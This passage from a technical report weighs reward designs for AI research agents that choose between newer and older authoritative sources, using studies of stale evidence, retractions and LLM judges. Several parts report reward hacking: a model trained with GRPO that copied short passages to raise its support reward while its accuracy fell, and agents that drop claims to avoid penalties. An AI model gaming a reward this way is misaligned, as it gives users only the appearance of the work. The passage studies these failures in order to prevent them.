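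None of these figures measures how long a document takes to become wrong. NICE's updates included new hyperlinks and clearer wording, and even a "major" update could leave the advice unchanged. A review with a signal may also still have the right conclusion. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* covered Cochrane reviews from 2010 and their updates up to 2017. Among 204 updated reviews that combined trial results for a main outcome, the conclusion changed in only eight.

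The break-even age depends heavily on the choice of measure. In the earlier example, the older source is 95% reliable and the newer one 70%, so Shojania's half-life makes the newer source the better choice after 2.4 years. If instead 2.8% of reviews change their conclusion every three years, roughly the figures in Bastian's cohort, the half-life is about 73 years and the break-even age is 32 years. This second estimate is crude, because Cochrane doesn't choose at random which reviews to update. A report can use the slow rate when it cites a review for the claim that a drug works, but it should use the fast rate when it quotes the size of the benefit from the same review.

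### One field, different lifetimes

The COVID-19 recommendations differed widely in how long they lasted, even though they concerned one disease. Half of the recommendations on drugs ended within 335 days, while half of those on other interventions, such as breathing support and rehabilitation, ended within 775 days.

Those medians exaggerate the difference. On any given day in force, drug recommendations were only 22% more likely to end than the others. For the others, the median and the 75th percentile were both 775 days, so many of them must have ended at the same age, probably because NICE withdrew or merged whole guidelines. The 25th percentiles are more informative, at 161 days for drug recommendations and 354 days for the others.

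Shojania and colleagues found a similar spread across medicine, with signals appearing for cardiovascular reviews at 2.7 times the rate for others. A reward that used such figures to set one rate per specialty would still be too coarse, because information within a specialty ages at different rates. Treatment advice and the cause of ulcers belong to the same specialty, and in Chronofy's hospital records, diagnoses needed no decay while laboratory results from the same patients aged quickly.

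### Retracted papers and missed replacements

Authoritative sources can also lose their standing without any visible change. When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws the findings, often without replacing them. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) notes that readers can still find an archived copy from before the retraction, or a Wikipedia page that relies on the paper. A recency bonus could make this worse by favouring a new page that repeats the withdrawn findings.

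Language models may not warn on their own that a paper has been retracted or questioned. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. None of the reports mentioned the problem. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so the result is weak evidence about current agents with access to search.

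The same paper proposes a score for AI systems that write about science:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

The score doesn't penalise a report for discussing a retraction, and software can calculate the score from public retraction records. But the score depends on the number of other citations. A report with one retracted paper among its five supporting citations scores 0.80, and adding 15 sound citations raises the score to 0.95, even if the main conclusion still rests on the retracted paper.

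Replacements are easy to miss because they often use different words from the documents they replace. Bacellar gives the example of asking whether a flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. The original warning contains nearly all the words of the question. The release note for the fix reads "fixed in version 4.17.12", and it ranked 420th out of 2,300 documents by similarity to the question.

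Bacellar tested a two-stage search that first finds the relevant document and then looks for anything that supersedes it. A search succeeded if its top five results supported the right answer and included a replacement for every superseded document among them.

| Collection | Similarity search | Two-stage search |
|---|---|---|
| Software security advisories | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| Overruled Supreme Court decisions | 17.2% | 92.6% |
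| US drug records | 6.4% | 77.4% |

With ordinary search results, GPT-4o mini answered that a flaw had no patch on 39% of the questions where a patch existed. The two-stage search reduced this to 16%. The collections concentrate on superseded documents, so ordinary questions would produce fewer failures. They also concern things that a program can match by name or number, such as a drug or a registered software flaw, and many scientific claims have no such name or number.

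### What outdated evidence does to answers

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test of 96,124 questions to see what happens when current and outdated evidence appear together. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found sentences that editors had changed. A small language model filtered out changes of wording, leaving changes of fact. A larger model then wrote a question for each remaining pair of sentences, with the new sentence as current evidence and the old one as outdated evidence.

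The team searched a collection that held both versions of the articles, and ran the searches with and without a penalty for age. The table gives the share of questions for which each kind of document appeared in the top five results.

| Search method | Current document found | Outdated document found |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Relevance with a penalty for age | 70.2% | 49.5% |

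Without the penalty, the search engine found outdated documents slightly more often than current ones. The penalty removed many of the outdated documents, but it also removed the current document for about one question in six. An article can be current without having been edited recently, so newer pages on other subjects had probably replaced these documents.

Ouyang and colleagues then gave three models four passages per question. One was always current. The other three were either all irrelevant or a mix of two irrelevant passages and one outdated one.

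| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% | 80.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 68.5% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the models gave "don't know" answers. The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage's last edit and an instruction to prioritise current information, so the models had what they needed. Accuracy also depended on the order of the passages. Llama 3.1 70B was right 88.0% of the time with the newest passage first and 74.4% with the oldest first. Qwen did better with the oldest first, at 61.7% against 40.8% with the newest first.

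These results support a preference for recency more strongly than results from the open web would, because the newest document in this test is nearly always the right one, as Hu and colleagues showed. Ouyang and colleagues add that their outdated pages are earlier versions of the same article, whereas outdated pages on the web come from many places and differ much more.

#### Newer models

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same effect in two other Qwen models. Replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete one made both models less accurate, and every new error repeated the obsolete value. But the "current" facts in this test were invented and often contradicted what the models had learned in training, which made the obsolete ones unusually persuasive.

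*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) avoided that problem by collecting 317 real cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official sources had reversed an answer. One was the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. The study counted an error only if the model had answered correctly without any document and then changed its answer after reading an outdated one.

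On medical questions, an outdated document with a neutral heading overturned 30% of a small Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a small Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. The standard version of the test includes the instruction to follow the document, so GPT-5.5 may have changed some of those answers because of the instruction rather than because it wrongly trusted the document.

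In another experiment, the team gave four models the same old evidence for 50 questions and dated each question either before or after the answer changed. A model that took the dates into account should have switched answers, but dates alone had little effect. Stating in the prompt when the evidence had stopped applying helped far more. Qwen 2.5 72B then switched on all 50 questions, and Llama 3.1 70B on 47 or 50, depending on the format. The models had only two answers to choose from, though, so the new one was easy to pick once the prompt ruled out the old one. An agent writing a report would still have to find the new answer.

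Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking documents by a mixture of relevance and recency before the model read them. This reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document.

### The case for each default

An agent needs a default for cases where an older authoritative source disagrees with a newer weak one and the agent can't establish whether anything has superseded the older source.

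The argument for recency starts from the fact that only a page written after a change can report it. Authoritative bodies can take years to confirm a change, and some reviews are already out of date when they appear. Search makes this worse because ranking by links favours old pages, and ranking by similarity favours documents that share the question's wording. Once an outdated page is in the model's context, the model often bases its answer on it. The argument is strongest for information that changes regularly, such as treatment advice, prices, software versions and the names of office-holders.

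The argument for authority is that the correct answer has seldom changed since the older source appeared. Suppose the two sources have the same reliabilities as before and their errors are independent. If only 3% of claims of this kind have changed, then when the sources disagree, the odds are about five to one that the older one is right, because a mistake in the newer page is much more likely than a real change. This argument is strongest for established scientific findings, historical facts and the results of a particular study. It also applies to laws that change rarely, though checking an official register is better than relying on any default.

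The two arguments differ mainly over what share of the relevant claims have changed. If half have, the odds favour the newer source by about 2.6 to one, and the odds are even at 26%. Among Shojania's reviews, the share passed 26% a little over two years after publication, if any signal counts as a change. Among causal findings that have survived forty years of testing, it may never reach that level.

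### The two *Helicobacter* claims

In August 2024, the College's 2017 treatment guideline was seven years old, but the College had not yet replaced it. An agent could have cited it as the College's latest advice, as long as the agent gave the guideline's date and looked for newer evidence on antibiotic resistance. Based on how long Shekelle and colleagues found that guidelines stay current, one that old was more likely than not to need an update, so a credible newer source that disagreed with it deserved more weight than usual.

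In September the College replaced the 2017 edition, which then became the wrong citation for current treatment. If an agent had found only that edition and the accurate news item, the recency default would have led it to the right regimen. The 2017 edition is still the right source for what the College advised in 2020.

Authority should take priority by default for the causal claim. The 1984 paper is old, but nothing has superseded it. A report on the history of the discovery should cite the paper. A report that says *H. pylori* causes ulcers could also cite the College's 2024 guideline to show that specialists still accept the finding after forty years. Last month's blog post is newer than both, but it doesn't count as a check on the finding unless its author has examined new evidence.

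## Reward designs that set the trade-off claim by claim

A developer can use at least five reward designs to set the balance between recency and authority separately for each claim. The designs differ in what information the LLM judge needs and in which mistakes can increase an agent's reward.

Suppose an agent answers the two-part *Helicobacter* question in October 2026, while the 2024 guideline is still in force, and can choose among the five sources below. All the scores are illustrative. Quality represents a source's authority and, in formulas that need it, its reliability. Freshness falls linearly from 1 for a page dated today to 0 for a page ten or more years old.

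| Source | Claim it supports | Quality | Freshness | Additive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 guideline | Older treatment advice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2024 guideline | Current treatment advice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Unsigned page dated this week | Older treatment advice | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1984 paper | The bacterium causes ulcers | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Unsigned page dated this week | The bacterium causes ulcers | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

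Each source fully supports its claim, so a citation-support reward scores them all the same. The additive bonus (quality plus freshness) ranks the 2024 guideline first on treatment. But it also ranks the unsigned treatment page above the 2017 guideline whose advice the page repeats, and the unsigned causation page above the original paper.

### Scaling the recency bonus by need

The smallest change to the additive bonus is to multiply freshness by *p*, the probability that the claim needs a recent source:

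score = quality + *p* × freshness

With *p* at 0.05 for the causal claim, the 1984 paper outscores the unsigned page by 0.90 to 0.45. The estimate of *p* can be fairly rough, because the paper stays ahead as long as *p* is below 0.5. On treatment, where *p* is 0.9, an accurate news item with a quality of 0.4 scores higher than the 2017 guideline, as it would for any *p* above 0.56.

*Search-G1* (2026) uses a reward with a similar structure to teach agents when to search. It multiplies an estimate of how much the answer depends on the retrieved evidence by an estimate of how poorly the model could have answered from memory, so an agent gets little credit for a search it didn't need. The system keeps updating the second estimate because the model's abilities change during training. A developer would have to update *p* too, but because the subject itself can start or stop changing.

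This design is easy to run because the judge needs only the claim and the source's date. However, *p* depends on the claim and not on what the page contains. The unsigned page therefore gets its full bonus for treatment even though it contains nothing new, and it scores 1.30 to the 2017 guideline's 0.99.

The scaled bonus can also change what the agent writes about. The best treatment source earns 1.62 and the best causal source only 0.90, so if the reward averages over claims, the agent gains by writing more about treatment. A developer could turn the bonus into a penalty for staleness:

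score = quality − *p* × (1 − freshness)

This still ranks the sources for each claim in the same order, but the best source for the causal claim now earns 0.85 and the best source for the treatment claim earns 0.72, so the agent gains by avoiding claims about treatment. Scoring a fixed list of required claims, with zero for any that are missing, would remove most of this incentive.

### A decay rate for each type of claim

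The second design multiplies quality by a decay that depends on the type of claim:

score = quality × 0.5^(age / half-life)

This is the older source's current reliability in the break-even calculation. Suppose treatment advice has a half-life of six years, close to Shekelle's estimate for clinical guidelines, and established causal findings have a half-life of 500 years. The 2024 guideline then scores 0.71, the 2017 guideline 0.32 and the 1984 paper 0.85.

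The judge has to assign each claim to a type, and a wrong assignment can greatly lower a source's score. If the judge classifies the causal claim as treatment advice, the paper's score falls from 0.85 to less than 0.01. Under the scaled bonus, the same mistake would leave the paper's score at 0.90, but the unsigned page would then score higher.

The judge also needs the date when someone last checked the claim. The unsigned treatment page scores 0.40, higher than the 2017 guideline, if the judge uses the date on the page, but 0.14 if it uses the advice's actual age of nine years.

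Even with the right type and date, the formula discounts a document at an average rate, whether or not it has been replaced. By late 2031, the College's 2024 guideline would score no higher than a new unsigned page, even if it were still in force. If the College replaced a guideline one month after publishing it, the old edition would still score 0.89.

### A minimum authority, with freshness as a tie-breaker

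A developer can also refuse credit to weak sources and let freshness decide only among the rest:

score = 0 if quality is below the minimum

score = support + 0.1 × freshness otherwise

DR Tulu's judge scores support in steps of 0.5, so freshness can't make up for weaker support of the same claim. With a minimum quality of 0.6, both unsigned pages score zero. Under this rule, as in Yahoo's table of grades, newness can't offset a page's poor quality.

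Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe a reward of this kind for SearchLLM, which writes answers for the AI search feature of the Chinese social platform RedNote. They warn that under a plain weighted sum, a model exploits whatever is easiest to raise, such as length, at the expense of factual consistency. They therefore multiply two parts:

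reward = gate × utility

The utility is a weighted average of softer goals, such as conciseness and handling conflicting evidence. The gate covers factual grounding, basic answer quality and format. It is the geometric mean of the scores on these minimum criteria, after a small constant δ has softened them:

gate = [Π (score + δ) / (1 + δ)]^(1/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of minimum criteria. The constant δ prevents a single zero from making the training unstable, but it also means that an answer can fail a criterion completely and still earn some reward. With δ at 0.01, an answer that completely fails one of three criteria and passes the others perfectly keeps 21% of its reward. If it fails one of ten, it keeps 63%. A developer who adds authority to a long list of minimum criteria may therefore get a much weaker minimum than intended.

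In online tests, SearchLLM increased RedNote's rate of "valid consumption" by 1.03% and reduced repeat searches by 2.81%. The tests compared whole systems and measured user behaviour, so they don't show whether the gate improved the choice of sources. The gate also has no criterion for authority.

A minimum authority score works badly just after a fact changes. In September 2024, an accurate news item might have scored zero while the 2017 guideline earned nearly full credit. The tie-breaker gives the superseded guideline 1.01 and the current one 1.08, a gap that other differences between reports can easily hide. When reports are otherwise equal, however, GRPO magnifies that gap, even on settled claims where the newer source is no better. Because the minimum is all or nothing, a judge that scores a page 0.61 instead of 0.59 changes whether the page earns any credit.

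### A penalty for superseded sources

The fourth design gives no bonus for newness. It penalises a citation only if a later statement has replaced what the agent cites it for, and only if the agent could have found the replacement:

score = quality − λ × superseded × findable

The last two factors are each 0 or 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 1, the 2017 guideline scores −0.1 for current treatment, while the 1984 paper scores 0.9 regardless of its age.

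The judge has to apply "superseded" to individual claims rather than whole documents, so the 2017 guideline loses no points when an agent cites it for the link to ulcers. The unsigned page should lose a full point for repeating the old advice, even though nobody has replaced the page itself. If the judge checked only whether a document had an official successor, the page would score 0.4, higher than the guideline.

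The "findable" factor removes the penalty when an agent's search tools couldn't return the replacement. The evaluator has to check this with its own search, because otherwise an agent could avoid the penalty by searching less. That search also has to be broad, because a system that keeps only the documents most similar to the query can, as Grofsky notes, discard the newest relevant one before freshness is scored. For a fixed document collection, a developer could use a map like the one in MiRAGE, in which Martin and colleagues link each reference claim to every document that supports it.

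#### What legal systems can supply

Law provides unusually good data for this design because statutes have official start and end dates. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* introduces LegalSearch-R1, an agent that can search every historical version of 16 major Chinese statutes. Each article includes the dates it was in force, and the search returns only the articles that applied at the relevant time.

In one case the paper describes, a dispute over an inheritance between 2001 and 2004 depended on whether a recorded will could override a notarised one. Under the old Inheritance Law it couldn't, but the 2021 Civil Code changed the priority of notarised wills. LegalSearch-R1 retrieved the old law and answered correctly. The baseline systems applied the current code and reached the opposite conclusion, a mistake that a recency bonus would have rewarded.

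Court decisions are harder because a later ruling may overturn only part of an earlier one. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Thomson Reuters trained for legal, tax and news research. It points out that some very old precedents remain binding while later rulings have superseded others. One reward scores the model on pairing overruling paragraphs with the paragraphs they overrule, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If there are four true pairs and the model lists five, three of them correctly, it earns 0.67. A judge would need the same skill for the 2017 guideline. But the pairing task is separate from the research reports, and the rewards for those reports don't deduct anything for citing an overruled paragraph.

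This design often can't be applied outside law and official guidance, and even for official guidance the penalty can come late. In August 2024, the 2017 guideline would have received no penalty, however strong the newer evidence on antibiotic resistance was.

### Rewarding the current answer

The last design leaves the source's age out and rewards the correct fact for a stated date. A rubric item might require a report to name bismuth quadruple therapy as the College's first choice as of October 2026. The formula that Shao and colleagues use for DR Tulu can score such items:

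score = Σ (weight × judgment) / Σ positive weights

Weights can be negative, so an item can penalise an error. Suppose the treatment item has a weight of 2 and an item on the cause of ulcers has a weight of 1. A third item, with a weight of −1, applies if the report recommends PPI triple therapy as the standard treatment.

| Report | Score |
|---|---|
| Both answers correct | 1.00 |
| Cause correct, treatment left open | 0.33 |
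| Cause correct, old treatment recommended | 0 |

Because of the negative item, an agent that can't find the current advice scores higher if it leaves the question open than if it repeats the old answer. Without that item, the last two reports would tie.

DR Tulu might drop this penalty, though, because it removes any criterion added during training on which all the reports score the same. That would happen if every report recommended the old treatment. A developer should therefore include the penalty in the initial criteria, which stay in force throughout training.

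The judge only has to compare the report with the criterion, but whoever writes the criterion has to know the current answer. DeepRubric already attaches supporting documents to each factual criterion, and a second model checks that the documents support it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues kept 9,064 of about 10,000 candidate questions after this check. Adding an as-of date to each criterion would be easy, but the check would then also require a search for later documents.

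#### Evidence from dated legal questions

LegalSearch-R1 provides the best evidence that an agent can learn from dated answers. Its training set has 3,584 questions, 2,104 of which mention a specific year. Although the reward covers only format and correctness, searches that included a date rose from about 100 to more than 250 over 112 training steps.

LegalSearch-R1 averaged 55.9 on seven legal tasks, compared with 39.2 for the best competing research agent built on the same model. Much of its lead came from reciting the text of a statute as it stood in a given year. It scored 96.7 on this task and the competitor scored 54.0, but LegalSearch-R1 could look up the text in its database and the competitor couldn't. Without this task, LegalSearch-R1 averaged 49.1, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no search tools and averaged 48.4.

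*Can LLMs Time Travel?* overstates the role of reinforcement learning by attributing the increase in dated searches entirely to it. The paper reasons that all the research agents shared a base model and system prompt. But the competing agents had also been trained on the legal questions and made far fewer dated searches, so the statute database or other differences in the method must have contributed.

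A dated rubric item also doesn't reward an agent for choosing the better of two sources that give the right answer. An agent gets full marks whether it uses the 1984 paper or the unsigned page on causation. If an item is out of date, the reward penalises every agent that finds the new answer.

### The five designs side by side

Scores in this table are comparable only within a column and for the same claim. The supersession penalty applies to the claim, as it should.

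| Source | Additive bonus | Scaled bonus | Decay by type | Minimum authority | Supersession penalty | Dated rubric item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Treatment* | | | | | | |
| 2017 guideline | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.01 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2024 guideline | 1.7 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 1.08 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Unsigned page, old advice | 1.4 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| *Causation* | | | | | | |
| 1984 paper | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1 |
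| Unsigned new page | 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Every method ranks the 2024 guideline first, but this is an easy test because no other treatment source is both as new and as good. The designs differ more when none of the eight reports in a GRPO group cites it. The scaled bonus and the decay then train the agent to cite the unsigned page, while the minimum authority and the supersession penalty train it to cite the 2017 guideline. The dated rubric item gives both sources zero, so it doesn't train the agent to prefer either, which is reasonable when both are wrong.

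Now suppose the unsigned page is an equally new and weak news item that reports the 2024 advice correctly. The scaled bonus and the decay give it the same scores as before, 1.30 and 0.40, because neither formula depends on the page's content. Both rank it above the 2017 guideline, which is now the correct order. The supersession penalty raises its score from −0.6 to 0.4, and the rubric item raises it from 0 to 1. Only the minimum authority still ranks the old guideline first.

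A developer can fix the dated rubric item's weakness on causation by multiplying its score by the source's quality. The 2024 guideline and the 1984 paper then each get 0.9, the accurate news item and the unsigned page on causation each get 0.4, and both sources of old treatment advice get zero. This ranks every source correctly, but it requires a known answer for each claim, which is the hardest information to get for open-ended questions.

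### Published rewards for time and authority

Several training projects from 2025 and 2026 reward some aspect of timing or authority, but none tests how much weight a newer, weaker source should get against an older, stronger one.

*LARF* (2026) has an explicit timeliness score. It trains a model to judge search results by labelling them on five dimensions, and the reward for each dimension falls as the model's label gets further from the reference label. The training also checks labels against a set of rules, one of which is that outdated content should not get a high timeliness label. But the model gets the same reward for correctly labelling a page stale as for correctly labelling one fresh, so the method is useful for training a judge but doesn't teach an agent which page to cite.

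The time term in the reward for *Memory-T1* favours past conversations held close to the period the question asks about, and penalises statements from outside that period. But a source from around a given date may not be valid on that date. For a question about the College's advice in 2020, such a term could reward choosing a blog post from 2020 over the 2017 guideline, which was still in force. Start and end dates like those in LegalSearch-R1's database would avoid this.

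*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses experts' citations as its standard for a good source. It shows an agent a passage from a published paper and rewards the agent only for finding the paper that the author cited. Many such examples could teach the agent when researchers cite an original study and when they prefer a recent one. But each citation reflects the date of writing. An author who wrote about *Helicobacter* treatment in 2020 would have cited the 2017 guideline, so an agent trained on that passage should see only sources available in 2020.

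The Thomson models have a detailed reward for citations, but it contains no term for a source's date or standing. Each claim earns a fixed amount:

| Relation between claim and cited evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Fully supported | 1.0 |
| Partly supported | 0.5 |
| No citation | 0.1 |
| Cited evidence is irrelevant | 0.05 |
| Cited evidence contradicts the claim | 0 |

During the first stage of reinforcement learning, the share of fully supported claims in the smaller model's reports rose from about 47% to 65%, and the share without citations fell from about 13% to 1%. Both are good results for support, but neither measures whether the model chose better sources.

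Another part of the reward could lower a report's score for citing the best source repeatedly. It divides the number of distinct sources by a sum in which a source cited *n* times counts as √*n*. A report that cites only the 2024 guideline, for four claims, scores 0.5, while one that cites a different page for each claim scores 1. Chen, Parker and colleagues added this term to stop the model from repeatedly citing one easy source, but a guideline can be the right source for several claims.

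Dr.Credit has a safeguard that would suit a reward with a freshness term. Zhu, Wang and colleagues score each claim by combining the support from all its sources with the fraction of those sources that support it individually. If an agent cites the guideline and an irrelevant new page, the fraction is one half and the claim's score drops from 1 to 0.67. But adding a new page that only copies the guideline doesn't lower the score.

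### Checks before training

A developer can find many of these problems by scoring a few hundred test reports before training starts.

#### Swap the dates

A developer can check the reward by swapping the dates of two sources and leaving their text unchanged. For a settled claim, the scores should barely change. If the 1984 paper and the unsigned page on causation swap dates, the paper gains 1.0 under the additive bonus but only 0.05 under the scaled one. Scores for support and relevance shouldn't change at all, and if they do, the judge is probably counting the date twice. The developer should also rescore some unchanged pages to see how much the scores vary by chance.

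#### Add a re-dated copy

Another check is to put today's date on a superseded document and change nothing else. In the next table, we assume that the judge still credits the copy with the College's authority.

| Reward | 2024 guideline | 2017 guideline with today's date |
|---|---|---|
| Additive bonus | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Scaled bonus | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| Decay by type | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Minimum authority | 1.08 | 1.10 |
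| Supersession penalty | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Dated rubric item | 1.00 | 0 |

The copy scores higher than the current guideline under the additive bonus and under three of the five designs. The two designs that pass compare the advice itself with a known replacement or answer. A developer who prefers one of the other three needs a separate way to detect false dates, such as looking for older copies of the same text.

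#### Include settled claims

The test set needs settled claims as controls, because a set made up only of changing facts would make any preference for new pages look better than it is. Each control should offer a strong old source and a weak new one. The set should also include questions about the past, like the Chinese inheritance case, for which the newest law gives the wrong answer.

The developer should use the same controls to compare the agent before and after training. If there are 200 control claims and the agent initially cites the stronger source for 80% of them, a change of less than about eight percentage points could easily be chance. Counting how many reports include the settled claims is also useful, because an agent can avoid a penalty for old sources by leaving those claims out.

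#### Refresh the reference answers

A rubric can go out of date quickly even when each item changes slowly. If a rubric has ten independent items, each with a half-life of ten years, the chance that all ten are still correct after one year is 50%. Each item should therefore include its as-of date, its source and a date for the next check. A developer who updates an item also has to update any saved pages, or the rubric will require a fact that the agent can't find.

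The test set should include some of the mistakes models make when new pages mislead them. In TREK, filtering helped two models against re-dated and fabricated pages, which is a reason to test the judge with and without an instruction to look for them.

#### Run a short pilot

Scoring fixed reports with a reward can't show what an agent will learn when trained on it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on a reward for supported sentences. The reward rose to 98.9 out of 100, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 and the share of correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The model had learned to copy short passages from its sources. Common defences only made it switch to a different shortcut.

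All five designs rely on some kind of support score, so they could produce the same behaviour. A short pilot run should track length, copying and correctness alongside the reward. It should also track the average age and quality of the cited pages, separately for settled and time-sensitive claims.

### Cost and judge error

The scaled bonus and the decay add the least work to judging. Thomson's reward system extracts the claims from a report once and reuses them for every reward that needs them, and the same call could return each claim's type or its need for recent sources. The supersession penalty requires extra searches, but reports on the same question often cite the same pages, so the evaluator can reuse the results. Dated rubric items add little work during training but require a lot beforehand, because someone has to write them and keep them current.

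Judging already takes a noticeable share of computing time. Chen, Parker and colleagues set aside 32 graphics processors for LLM judges throughout reinforcement learning. From their figures, this comes to about 6,400 of 50,500 processor-hours (13%) for the larger model and 22% for the smaller one. To limit the resources needed, they check several claims in one call, use smaller judges for easier tasks and store documents locally.

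They also measure whether a judge's scores are consistent enough to train on. The judge scores the same reports several times, which separates real differences between reports from random variation in the scoring:

(signal / noise)² = (variance between reports, one score each / variance when rescoring the same report) − 1

If the first variance is 0.05 and the second is 0.04, the result is 0.25, so the signal is half as large as the noise. Chen, Parker and colleagues found that this ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training, and they use it to reject noisy judges early.

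A consistent judge can still be wrong. One that always treats the 2017 guideline as current has no random variation, but training would teach the agent the same mistake. Chen, Parker and colleagues therefore use the ratio only as a first screen and rely on human experts to decide whether a judge measures the right thing.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) cites evidence that a flawed reward can still improve a model if it points in the right direction. This is encouraging for support scores, where many errors are probably random, but less so for claims whose correct answer has changed, because a judge's knowledge has a cutoff and its errors will tend to favour the older answer. When *Can LLMs Time Travel?* tested models on Chinese statutes without search, all of them did better on versions from 2021 and 2022, close to the end of their training data, than on earlier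 or later ones.

The benchmark in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* also takes its reference labels from a panel of six LLM judges. The panel can average out one model's mistakes, but if all six learned the same outdated advice, they will agree on the wrong answer. To measure this error, a developer needs claims whose changes people have checked against dated official documents.
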